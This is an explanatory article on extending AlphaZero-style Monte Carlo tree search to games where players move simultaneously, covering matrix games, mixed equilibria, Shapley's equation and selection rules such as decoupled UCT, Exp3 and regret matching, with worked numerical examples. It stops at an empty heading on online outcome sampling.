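# AlphaZero-style tree search in games where players move at the same time

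## How does AlphaZero work, and where does it assume that players take turns?

AlphaZero learns to play a board game by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. A neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising. A tree search looks ahead to correct those estimates, and the network then trains on the corrected estimates. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), at the AI company DeepMind, introduced the algorithm in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* gave a fuller account in the journal *Science* in December 2018. By then AlphaZero had played 1,000 chess games against the champion program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It had won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion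 program in shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor.

In chess, shogi and Go, players take turns. In many other games, called simultaneous-move games, players choose at the same moment, and each sees the position but not the others' current choices. Rock-paper-scissors is one example. Another is Battlesnake, a video game that some AI researchers use as a test, in which two or four snakes all pick a direction at once. A vehicle chase is also a simultaneous-move game, because the pursuer and the vehicle it is chasing steer at the same time. AlphaZero's search does not carry over to these games unchanged, because several of its steps depend on players taking turns.

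### One simulation of the search

The network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability, which is higher for more promising moves. The value estimates how the game will end for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). In chess the policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

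Without search, the network is only a decent player. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, rated 3,055. With search, it rated 5,185.

That search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions by repeated simulations and averages their results. Each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a legal move. For every branch, the program stores the number of visits, the sum of the values those visits returned, their average, and the prior, the probability that the network's policy gave the move.

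A simulation starts at the current position, the root, and walks down the tree. At each node it takes the move with the highest score:

score = value + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

"Value" is the move's average value so far, "visits" is the number of times the search has tried the move, "total visits" is the sum of visits to all moves at the node, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks with each visit to the move.

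Take a node with three moves, 16 visits in total and c = 1, so that √16 = 4:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 4 / 11 ≈ 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.2 × 4 / 3 ≈ 0.27 | 0.27 |

The search tries the second move. The network gave the first move a higher probability, but ten visits have removed most of its bonus, and the second move has a higher average value so far.

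The walk continues until it reaches a leaf, a position whose moves are not yet in the tree. The program adds a branch for each legal move and runs the network once on the position. The policy output supplies the priors for the new branches, and the value output estimates how good the position is. Older versions of MCTS made that estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. The *AlphaZero* documentation for OpenSpiel, an open-source library of game algorithms, describes AlphaZero's search as ordinary MCTS with the network replacing the random playouts and uniform priors.

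In the backup step, the search passes the leaf's value up to the root, adding one visit to each branch on the path and including the new value in that branch's average. Suppose the simulation through the second move returns −0.30 for the player who made that move. The move's four earlier visits summed to 0.80, so the sum is now 0.50 over five visits and the average falls from 0.20 to 0.10. With 17 total visits, the three scores become about 0.29, 0.31 and 0.27. The second move still has the highest score, but one more bad result would make the search choose a different move.

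AlphaZero's backup averages the evaluations in a subtree, whereas traditional chess programs pass up the single best value at each level. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the spurious errors in its evaluations tend to cancel over a large subtree, while a search that takes the best value passes the largest error straight to the root. The average includes bad moves that nobody would play, but it moves towards the best move's value as visits concentrate on that move.

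### Training on its own games

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move and then converts the visit counts at the root into proportions. In the small example, the counts 10, 4 and 2 give 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. AlphaZero uses these proportions as probabilities to pick its move at random, so that its games vary. For the same reason, it mixes random noise into the priors at the root, which gives every legal move a chance of a visit. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

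It plays both sides of the game in this way until the rules produce a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Each position of the game then becomes a training example with two targets. The policy target is the set of visit proportions from the search at that position. The value target is the result of the game, seen from the side of the player who was to move there. Training lowers the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large network weights

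where v is the network's value, p its policy and π the visit proportions. The squared term pulls the value towards what actually happened. The sum, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy equals the visit proportions. If the network had the priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the search came back with 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, the sum starts at about 0.935 and can fall to 0.900 at best. So the network shifts a little weight to the first move, because the search visited it more than the prior alone suggested. (With only 16 simulations this happens even though the second move has the better average. With 800, the visits have time to catch up.)

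The improved network then guides the search in the next games, and its better priors and values make that search stronger, which produces better training targets. Silver and colleagues describe this loop in AlphaGo Zero as a kind of policy iteration, a classical reinforcement learning scheme that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and replaced it only when a newer one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero skips that test and always plays with the latest weights. Its chess training used 44 million games and 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, and took about nine hours on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

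The loop has known weaknesses. When the search can try only a few moves, its visit counts may be a worse guide than the network's own policy. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a variant named Gumbel AlphaZero. It samples a handful of candidate moves at the root, repeatedly drops the weaker ones, and builds the policy target from estimated values instead of visit counts. AlphaZero can also fall short of perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu) tested the algorithm on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game of eating a chocolate bar piece by piece. The correct moves are available for both games, and plain AlphaZero played both well but could not play optimally throughout.

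People now use AlphaZero-type systems mostly as strong players to learn from or measure with. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) descends directly from AlphaZero. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the engine keeps the same selection formula but now uses a transformer network and predicts separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *WallZero* (2026) applies the method to the board game WallGo, and Wang and colleagues used it to find which rule changes make a block puzzle harder. Hobbyists also use the method. In *Amber Eye*, the developer 8e9f reports training an engine for the card game Slay the Spire on one desktop computer for about a month, after which it won 90 of 100 sample runs. Players take turns in chess and WallGo, and the other two games have a single player.

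### Where the turns come in

At every node of AlphaZero's tree, exactly one player chooses a move. The visit counts, averages and priors all belong to that player's moves, and the selection formula picks the move with the highest score. The opponent replies one level further down, at a node where they have already seen the move. This arrangement has no natural equivalent when players choose simultaneously. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) explains that in a game with turns a player can wait and respond to the other's action, whereas in a simultaneous game the player also has to predict it.

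The backup depends on turns too. The network gives its value from the viewpoint of the player to move, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so the value's sign has to flip at each level on the way up the tree. Say White moves at the root, Black replies, and the network gives +0.6 for White at the resulting position. Black's reply gets credited with −0.6 and White's original move with +0.6. The written update for AlphaGo Zero adds v at each step and leaves the flip to the convention about viewpoints, which is a common source of bugs in reimplementations. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* has an equivalent version with one fixed viewpoint, where one player maximises a single value, the other minimises it, and the algorithm must track whose turn it is. When both players move at once, there is no single player to move, so neither version works as it stands.

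That problem alone would be easy to fix, by always storing the value for the same player. What can't be fixed by bookkeeping is that AlphaZero looks for one best move. In a two-player game with turns, where one side's win is the other's loss and nothing is hidden, such a move always exists. Start from a position where every move ends the game. The player to move takes the best result, and that result is the position's value. One step earlier, the opponent chooses among positions whose values are now settled, and takes the one that suits the opponent best. Working backwards like this gives every position a value and at least one move that secures it. (There may be ties, and then any of the tied moves will do.)

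This is why AlphaZero can play its most visited move every time. An opponent who could predict its moves would gain nothing, because the opponent sees each move before replying anyway. It is also why the averages in the tree settle, since the visits can concentrate on one move. Becker and Sunberg (2025) explain in *Simultaneous AlphaZero* that fixed choices are enough in turn-based games with nothing hidden, but simultaneous games call for randomised ones, and they name this difference as a central complication in extending the method.

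### Choosing at the same moment

The smallest simultaneous-move game is a matrix game. It lasts one step, and a table lists the payoff for every joint move (a combination of the players' moves). Here is one with two players and two moves each. Each number is the row player's payoff, and the column player receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum.

| | Column plays first move | Column plays second move |
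|---|---|---|
| Row plays first move | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays second move | −1 | 1 |

The row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ, so whatever they choose, one of them would do better by switching. If both play their first move, the column player does better by switching to the second. The row player then does better by switching to the second too, after which the column player goes back to the first and the row player follows. A player who commits to one move can therefore lose to an opponent who predicts it.

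The way out is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over a player's moves. Let the row player choose the first move with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The row player's average payoff depends on what the column player does:

- against the first column: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
- against the second column: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

A column player who knows p will pick the column that gives the row player the smaller payoff, so the row player chooses p to make that smaller payoff as large as possible. Raising p raises the payoff against the first column and lowers it against the second, so the best p is where the two payoffs are equal. Solving 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 0.4, and the payoff is then 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 against either column.

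The column player faces the same sum from the other side. If the column player chooses the first column with probability q, the first row earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 and the second row earns −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q. These meet at q = 0.4, and the row player then gets 0.2 from either row. (The two answers agree because this table happens to be symmetric. In general the two players mix differently.)

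With both players at 0.4, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The value of the game is 0.2, which is the most the row player can guarantee winning on average and the most the column player can be forced to lose on average. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game has such a value, and the players can always reach it with mixed strategies.

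Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent who responds to it as well as possible. If the row player always chooses the first row, the column player answers with the second column, and the row player gets −1 instead of the equilibrium value of 0.2. The exploitability is 0.2 − (−1) = 1.2. A row player who tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 against the first column and 0 against the second, so the column player's best response is the second column and the exploitability is 0.2. Choosing the first row with probability 0.4 reduces the exploitability to 0.

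Tossing a coin is slightly worse for the column player, because the first row earns 0.5 against it, which is 0.3 more than the column player needed to concede. Becker and Sunberg use a measure called NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone. When both players toss coins, the row player's average is 0.25. The row player could raise it to 0.5 and the column player could lower it to 0, so NashConv is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv always equals the sum of the two exploitabilities, here 0.2 + 0.3. NashConv is zero exactly when the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

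In a longer game, each joint move from a position where both players choose at once leads to a new position. If the values of all those new positions are available, they fill in a table like the one above, and the current position becomes a matrix game. The value of that matrix game then becomes an entry in the table one step earlier. Unlike in chess, the sizes of the values matter, not just their order. For example, if playing both first moves led to a second round of the original game, which is worth 0.2, instead of a payoff of 2, the top-left entry would drop from 2 to 0.2. The equation for the row player would become 0.2p − (1 − p) = 1 − 2p, which gives p = 0.625 and a value of −0.25.

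The row player's best outcome is now worth much less, but the row player should go for it more often, because the row player's mix has to keep the column player indifferent between the columns and the first column is now safer for the column player. In chess, lowering the value of the best move from 2 to 0.2 doesn't change which move to play, as long as it stays the best.

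## What goes wrong when both players move at once?

The easiest way to run AlphaZero on a simultaneous-move game is to pretend that the players take turns. The row player moves, the column player replies, and the search runs as it does in chess. The small matrix game from the previous section shows what goes wrong. Each player's two moves are labelled A and B here, because "first" and "second" will now refer to the order of play. The row player wins 2 if both play A, wins 1 if both play B, and loses 1 if the choices differ. The game is worth 0.2 to the row player, and in equilibrium each player plays A with probability 0.4.

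### Making the players alternate

If the row player goes first, the column player sees the move and picks the other one. The row player loses 1 either way, so the value is −1. If the column player goes first, the row player matches, so the column player loses 2 with A and 1 with B. The column player therefore picks B, and the value is +1. The value depends on an order of play that isn't in the rules, and neither answer is close to the simultaneous game's value of 0.2.

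The true value always lies between the values of the two turn-based versions of the game, in which one player or the other has to move first. Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues prove this in a few lines in *Using Double-Oracle Method and Serialized Alpha-Beta Search for Pruning*. A player who has to show their move effectively chooses among single moves, since mixing doesn't help against an opponent who sees the result before replying. A player whose move stays hidden can pick any of those moves or a mixture of them. Extra options can't lower the best payoff a player can guarantee, so showing the move is never better than hiding it. This gives the lower bound, and the same argument for the other player gives the upper bound.

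The bounds also hold in longer games, but the gap between them can grow. If the players repeat the small game ten times and add up the payoffs, the true value is 2, while the two turn-based versions give −10 and +10.

The moves the search picks are no better. A column player who trusts the tree in which they go first will play B every time. A row player who notices this will also play B every time and win 1 per game instead of 0.2. In the tree where the row player goes first, both of the row player's moves are worth −1, so the search gives no reason to prefer either. Averaging the two orders gives a value of 0, which is closer to 0.2, but players can't work out from this average that they should play A 40% of the time.

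### Treating a joint move as one choice

Another shortcut keeps the moves simultaneous and gives each node one branch per joint move, so four in this game. AlphaZero's selection formula then picks among the branches as if one player chose both moves. With enough simulations, the visits concentrate on the branch where both play A, and the estimated value approaches 2.

The row player controls only half of that branch. A column player who expects A will play B, and wins 1 instead of losing 2. The search has in effect assumed that the opponent cooperates. That would be fine if both players received the same payoff and one program moved for both of them. (With separate programs, even partners can fail to coordinate. As Mahlau and colleagues point out, each may settle on a different equilibrium.)

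It is a mistake to take the maximum over the whole table of joint-move values, because each player chooses only a row or only a column. Storing the table is correct, since a matrix game needs a value for every joint move.

### Playing the best-looking move

Suppose the program scores only the row player's moves, averaging over the column player's. Against a column player who chooses by coin toss, A looks better, so AlphaZero would play A every time in a match. An opponent who predicts this can hold the row player to −1, and always playing B guarantees no more than that either.

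This is the same −1 as in the tree where the row player goes first, because predicting a move helps the opponent as much as seeing it. Opponents who can predict the move are plausible, since in self-play training the opponent is a copy of the program, and a person who plays the program repeatedly can notice a pattern. The equilibrium mixture is safe against all of these opponents, but it plays A less than half the time, even though A looked better against an opponent who tosses a coin.

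### Averages against a changing opponent

Choosing moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, as AlphaZero does in training, does not solve the problem, because the statistics behind those proportions are flawed.

If the column player plays A with probability q, the row player earns 3q − 1 on average from A and 1 − 2q from B, so the value of each move depends on q. In chess a move's value also depends on the reply, but the best reply doesn't depend on how often the player chooses that move, so the search's average values can settle. Here the column player should switch to B when the row player plays A more than 40% of the time, and to A when the row player plays A less often than that.

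Suppose the column player plays A 80% of the time during the first 100 simulations and 10% of the time during the next 100, while the row player tries both moves evenly. The row player's average payoff is about 3 × 0.45 − 1 = 0.35 for A and 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10 for B, so the search prefers A. Against the column player's current strategy, however, A earns −0.7 and B earns 0.8. The averages describe an opponent who plays A 45% of the time, which the column player never did. If the row player had tried the two moves unevenly, each average would cover a different stretch of the opponent's behaviour, and comparing them would be even less meaningful.

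Visit counts can also be a poor training target, even when the opponent plays perfectly. At q = 0.4, both of the row player's moves earn 0.2, so only the exploration bonus in AlphaZero's formula separates them. Choosing the move with the larger bonus keeps visits roughly proportional to the network's priors. With priors of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, 800 simulations would split into about 720 and 80. The network would then be trained toward its own priors instead of the correct 40% for A and 60% for B. In a real search, the column player's statistics would react to the many visits to A, and the two players' strategies can end up cycling.

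Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*, measured how far visit counts can be from equilibrium. They used a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, whose equilibrium plays rock 1/16 of the time, paper 10/16 and scissors 5/16. They ran up to 100 million simulations with UCT, an older selection rule that also adds an exploration bonus to each move's average. The exploitability of the visit proportions stayed between 0.5 and 0.8. When the program broke near-ties between moves at random, exploitability fell to between 0.01 and 0.05, though the strategy still didn't seem to reach the exact equilibrium. So visit counts can give a decent mixture, but here that depended on how the program broke near-ties, which is easy to overlook.

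### A turn-based game with hidden moves

The players can take turns without changing the game if the first move stays hidden. The row player writes down a move and puts the paper face down, the column player chooses without looking, and then both reveal their moves.

In the small game, this produces a tree with one decision point for the row player and two for the column player, one after A and one after B. The column player can't tell these two apart, so they belong to the same information set, and a strategy has to use the same probabilities everywhere in an information set. This rules out the column player's winning plan from the ordinary turn-based tree, which was to answer A with B and B with A. The value is again exactly 0.2.

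But working backwards through this tree fails. If the row player wrote A, the column player's best choice is B, and if the row player wrote B, it is A. The column player's decision therefore depends on how likely the row player was to write each, so the column player's half of the turn can't be solved without the row player's half.

Methods for games with hidden information can handle simultaneous moves, and some are very strong. One of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, solved two-player limit Texas hold'em poker. But exact solvers for hidden-information games need memory proportional to the size of the whole game tree, and Bošanský and colleagues report that they perform poorly compared with methods built for simultaneous moves.

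The general methods handle a difficulty that simultaneous-move games don't have. In poker, a player's cards stay hidden for many rounds, so the value of a later position depends on what each player believes about the other's cards, and those beliefs depend on how both have played so far. In a simultaneous-move game, each move is hidden only until both players have chosen. Both then see the whole position, and its value depends only on what can follow. Becker and Sunberg say they avoid the hidden-move form because its generality stops a solver from treating the game as a sequence of matrix games.

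### A tree of matrix games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, turned this fact into an equation. For a position s it reads

V(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ V(s′) ]

Here a and b are the two players' moves, r is the row player's immediate payoff, and s′ is the next position. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later payoffs. The bracket is a table with a row for each a and a column for each b, and "val" is the equilibrium value of the matrix game with that table. If chance affects what happens next, V(s′) becomes an average over the possible next positions.

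If the column player has only one legal move, the table has a single column, and its value is the largest entry. If the row player has only one legal move, the value is the smallest entry. Ordinary backward reasoning, as in chess, is therefore the special case in which only one player at a time has a choice.

In a game that always ends, γ can be 1, and a program can simply work backwards from the final results. Games that can return to an earlier position need more care, because V then appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose that when both players choose A in the small game, the row player wins 2 and a coin toss decides whether they play again. The entry for A against A becomes 2 + V/2, and the equation for the whole game becomes

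V = (1 + V/2) / (5 + V/2)

If we first guess V = 0, the right-hand side is 0.2. Substituting 0.2 for V gives about 0.2157, repeating the step gives about 0.2169, and the values settle at about 0.217. The row player should now play A about 39% of the time, slightly less than before. A against A is now worth more to the row player, so a smaller chance of facing A is enough to deter the column player from playing A.

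This repeated substitution always works when every joint move has some chance of ending the game. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof. If no entry of a table changes by more than some amount, the value of the matrix game can't change by more than that amount. Here the game continues with probability at most one half, so each pass at least halves the error in the guess for V. There is only one solution, because a pass would leave any two solutions unchanged and yet also have to at least halve the difference between them.

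Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, restate the other half of Shapley's result, that with discounting both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position, not on how the opponent has played. In endless games without discounting, the players may need to keep track of past payoffs. The discounted result suits AlphaZero, whose network takes a position and returns a value and a policy, because both still exist as functions of the position.

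Becker and Sunberg use the same reasoning to bound the error that a poor network causes. If a search solves every matrix game down to depth D and uses the network's values at that depth, the error at the root is at most γ^D times the network's worst error. With γ = 0.9 and D = 5, that is 59% of the worst error. With γ = 1, the bound guarantees only that the error at the root is no larger than the network's worst error.

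### When taking turns does little harm

Not every simultaneous-move game needs randomised play. In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, the row player gets 2 or 0 from the first row and 3 or 4 from the second, depending on the column player's move. The second row is better whatever the column player does, and the column player's best answer limits the payoff to 3. Both turn-based versions also give 3, because the lower and upper bounds coincide whenever a matrix game has an equilibrium in single moves.

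To find out how common such positions are, Bošanský and colleagues solved small versions of several games and counted the positions where the equilibrium used a mixture. In Tron, two players leave walls behind them on a grid and try not to crash. In Goofspiel, they bid cards from identical hands for a series of prizes. In Oshi-Zumo, they bid coins to push a wrestler along a track. The pursuit game has two pursuers hunting one evader on a grid. These are the totals from their counts:

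| Game | Positions | Share with a mixed strategy | Where the mixing occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oshi-Zumo, 10 coins | 258,060 | 0.01% | Early, but not at the opening |
| Tron, 5 × 6 grid | 354,218 | 0.13% | Middle of the game |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 18,426 | 1.7% | Every round except the last |
| Pursuit, 4 × 4 grid | 257,713 | 3.0% | Last three steps |
| Randomly generated game | 69,905 | 70% | Throughout |

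If anything, the shares are too high, since a solver can return a mixture where a single move would do equally well. In games designed by people, nearly every position has an equilibrium in single moves. This helps explain why a turn-based tree has worked well enough in Tron, even though such a search can't find the equilibrium in general.

The raw shares of positions that need a mixed strategy understate the problem. Most Goofspiel positions are in the last round, when each player has one card left and nothing to decide. Without that round, the share rises from 1.7% to 8%, and after the first bid it is about a third. The opening position, which every game passes through, also needs a mixed strategy. In Tron, the positions that need one appear when both players reach the centre and fight over space, which is often when the game is decided. After that, the players mostly fill in the remaining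 squares efficiently.

A program can also check how much the order of play matters by searching with each player moving first and comparing the two values. If they match, that is the exact value, and the program only has to solve the matrix game when they differ. Bošanský and colleagues used this check to speed up exact solving. In seven-card Goofspiel, counting only wins, draws and losses, solving every matrix game meant evaluating 32 million positions and took more than two and a half hours. With the check, the program needed the full method for only 198,986 positions, about 0.6%, and finished in under four minutes.

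The saving was smaller when the players' payoff was the number of points they won. The program then had to evaluate more than 2 million positions, about 6%, and took 32 minutes. With only three possible results, many different lines of play lead to the same payoff, so the two orders often give the same value. When every point counts, knowing the opponent's move in advance helps more often.

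## How can a tree search choose moves for both players at once?

Solving Goofspiel exactly takes minutes with seven cards. The standard game has 13, and it has more than 2.4 × 10²⁹ possible endings when chance decides the order of the prizes. A program with one second to choose its bid can sample only a tiny fraction of them, so researchers adapted Monte Carlo tree search to simultaneous moves. They started years before AlphaZero, and used random playouts or hand-written evaluation functions where AlphaZero later used a neural network.

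### A matrix game at every node

In simultaneous-move Monte Carlo tree search (SM-MCTS), every node is a matrix game. It has a row for each move of one player, a column for each move of the other, and a child node for each joint move. Two copies of a selection rule work at the node, one for each player. A simulation goes like this:

1. Each copy picks a move for its player from the statistics at the node, without access to the other copy's pick.
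2. The simulation goes to the child for that joint move and repeats step 1 there. (If chance affects the next position, the program first draws an outcome at random.)
3. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it and estimates its value, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or with an evaluation function.
4. The program passes the result back up the path. At each node, the row player's copy receives the result and the column player's copy receives its negative, and both update their statistics.

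When time runs out, the statistics at the root give a mixed strategy for each player. The program uses only its own side's strategy and draws its move at random from it.

*Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2017) uses the same template and assumes that the copies share only the results that come back up the tree. In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013), the search tries every joint move at a node once before the selection rules take over. At the root alone, this takes four simulations if each player has two moves and 2,500 if each has 50.

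In one version of the small game from the first section, playing A against A leads to a second round instead of a payoff of 2. Suppose a simulation picks A and A at the root, then A and B in the second round, and so returns −1. The search records this result at both nodes, and at the root it counts towards the value of A against A.

In equilibrium the second round is worth 0.2 to the row player, but the root receives only single results such as −1, 1 and 2. Their average depends on how well the two copies at the lower node are playing at the time. Whether the averages converge to the right values depends on the selection rule and on what each node passes up, which the next section covers.

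Most selection rules come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide pulls between testing slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the one that looks best. In SM-MCTS each move is a machine, and its payout keeps changing because the opponent is learning too.

### Decoupled UCT

Decoupled UCT (DUCT) is the simplest adaptation. Each player runs UCT as if the other player were part of the machinery, and picks the move with the highest score:

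score = average payoff + C × √(ln(total visits) / visits)

C controls how much the search explores. A move with no visits has an infinite score, so the search tries every move early on. The node stores a visit count and a sum of payoffs for each move of each player, but nothing about joint moves. At the first bid of 13-card Goofspiel, it tracks 26 moves, while a full table of joint moves would have 169 entries.

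Suppose the search has tried each joint move of the small game once. The row player's averages are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and the column player's are −0.5 for A and 0 for B. Every move has two visits, so the bonuses are equal. The row player picks A, the column player picks B, and the row player loses 1. That lowers the row player's average for A to 0, the same as for B. The row player picks B next because A now has more visits and therefore a smaller bonus.

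With a neural network, the bonus can instead take AlphaZero's form, which also depends on the prior. Each player then needs a separate prior at every node, but the rest of the rule stays the same.

After the last simulation, the program can play its most visited move (DUCT(max)) or draw a move in proportion to the visit counts (DUCT(mix)). DUCT(max) can't reach an equilibrium that requires randomizing between moves, and DUCT(mix) may miss it too, as the next example shows.

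Despite this, the rule performed very well in general game playing, a competition in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and have to play it. CadiaPlayer, which used this kind of search, ranked first from 2007 to 2009 and again in 2012.

### How decoupled UCT gets stuck in a cycle

The standard counterexample comes from *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games* (Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, 2009). It is the rock-paper-scissors game with unequal payoffs from the previous section, here in its original scoring. The players split 100 points. A draw gives each player 50, rock beats scissors by 100 to 0, paper beats rock by 75 to 25, and scissors beats paper by 55 to 45. In the only equilibrium, both players choose paper most of the time and average 50 points each.

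When both players use the same constant C, their statistics become identical after about two dozen simulations. From then on they pick the same move, so every simulation ends in a draw. They cycle through rock, paper and scissors, and the visit proportions settle at one third each.

Each move's average payoff approaches 50, the correct value of the game, so neither player's statistics favor a change of strategy. But these averages come from matching moves, such as rock against rock and scissors against scissors. An opponent who isn't in step with the search can play rock every time. Against a player who chooses each move a third of the time, rock earns (50 + 25 + 100) / 3 ≈ 58.3. Decoupled UCT can't detect this, because it doesn't record which opposing move produced each result.

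The outcome also depends on C. With C = 100 for one player and 50 for the other, the first player was choosing scissors 81% of the time, paper 12% and rock 7% after about a million simulations. Always playing rock against that mixture earns 87.5 points out of 100.

Bošanský and colleagues give an even simpler case that needs no mixing. Depending on the column, the row player gets 0 or 1 from the first row and −1 or 0 from the second. The first row is always better by 1, and the column player should likewise always choose the first column. Suppose the program breaks ties by taking the first move on its list. The first simulation picks the first row and first column and scores 0. The second picks the two untried moves and also scores 0. All the averages are now equal, so the players alternate between these two joint moves forever, and each gives half of its visits to a move it should never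 play.

Choosing at random among tied moves stops the two players from moving in lockstep. Eventually a simulation pairs the first row with the second column, which gives a reward of 1, and the averages are no longer equal. This is why random tie-breaking helped so much in the rock-paper-scissors experiment. It doesn't guarantee convergence, because it matters only when scores are close (the experiment counted scores less than 0.01 apart as ties). Otherwise the statistics fully determine each move, and they still average over an opponent's changing strategy. In some games, randomised decoupled UCT got close to an equilibrium and then oscillated around it.

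### Exp3

Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It randomises every pick, which suits an opponent whose play keeps changing. For each move a, it stores an estimate S(a) of the total payoff the move would have earned if the player had chosen it in every simulation. With K moves, it picks a with probability

p(a) = (1 − γ) × exp(η S(a)) / Σ exp(η S(b)) + γ / K, where η = γ / K

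The sum runs over all the player's moves b. The first term favours moves with high totals, and the second is the exploration term. With γ = 0.1, the player picks uniformly at random in a tenth of the simulations.

After a simulation, the program rescales the payoff to lie between 0 and 1, divides it by the probability of the move it picked, and adds the result to that move's total. The division makes up for the simulations in which the player chose something else. If the player picks a move 10% of the time and earns 0.6 from it, each visit adds 6, or 0.6 per simulation on average. Decoupled UCT makes no such correction and averages a move's payoffs only over the simulations in which the player chose it.

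In the small game, payoffs run from −1 to 2. Suppose both players start with equal probabilities and the first simulation picks A for the row player and B for the column player. The row player's payoff of −1 rescales to 0, so the row player's totals don't change. The column player's payoff rescales to 1, and dividing it by B's probability of 0.5 adds 2 to B's total. With γ = 0.1, the column player's probability of choosing B rises only from 50% to about 52.2%.

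At the end, Exp3 picks its move from the average of its probabilities during the search. Bošanský and colleagues first subtract γ / K from each move's average probability to remove the effect of moves the search made only to explore. If the small game's average is 43% A and 57% B, subtracting 5 percentage points from each and rescaling gives about 42% and 58%.

Exp3's exponentials soon become too large for a computer to store. The usual fix compares every pair of moves, so the time per node grows with the square of the number of moves. Rescaling a game's payoffs also causes trouble when they cover a wide range, because the differences between good strategies shrink to almost nothing.

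### Regret matching

Regret matching works with the question of how much better another move would have done. For each of a player's moves, the node stores a running total of regret. When the two players pick their moves and the simulation returns a payoff, the update for every move b is

regret(b) = regret(b) + (average payoff of b against the opponent's actual move) − (payoff received)

For the move the player chose, the program uses the payoff it just received, so that move's regret doesn't change. For the other moves, it needs an average payoff for each joint move, which decoupled UCT doesn't keep. The program can store these averages in a table at the node or read them from the node's children.

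The player's next strategy gives each move a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as 0. If no regret is positive, all moves are equally likely. With probability γ, the search instead picks a move uniformly at random to explore, as Exp3 does.

Suppose one step in the small game starts with all regrets at 0, so both players choose their moves with equal probability, and the node already has the right average for each joint move. The simulation picks A for the row player and B for the column player, and the row player gets −1. Playing B against B would have given the row player 1, so the regret for B rises by 1 − (−1) = 2, while the regret for A stays at 0. The row player will therefore play B next with certainty, or with probability 95% once exploration with γ = 0.1 is mixed in.

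The column player won 1 with B but would have lost 2 with A, so the regret for A falls to −3. No regret is positive, so the column player again chooses A or B with equal probability.

Decoupled UCT would record much less from the same simulation. It would add one visit and a payoff of −1 to the row player's A, and one visit and a payoff of +1 to the column player's B. The row player's statistics for B wouldn't change, although the payoff of B against B was already available to the search.

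Regret matching overreacts at first, and its individual strategies can swing widely. Suppose the row player now plays B and the column player's coin comes up A. The row player gets −1 again, while A would have paid 2, so the regret for A rises to 3. With regrets of 3 and 2, the next strategy plays A 60% of the time. So far the row player's probabilities of choosing A have been 50%, 0% and 60%. The strategy that regret matching finally plays is the average of these, about 37% at this point, and the equilibrium is 40%. (An average this close after three steps is luck.)

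Only the ratios between regrets matter, so regret matching works without rescaling, whether a game pays out 1 or 1,000.

Once a node has an average for every joint move, a program can also skip the regrets and solve the table of averages as a matrix game. Lanctot's slides *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games* (2013) report preliminary Goofspiel matches for such a rule with a little random exploration added. It won about 48% of its games against regret matching and 79% against Exp3.

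### Online outcome sampling

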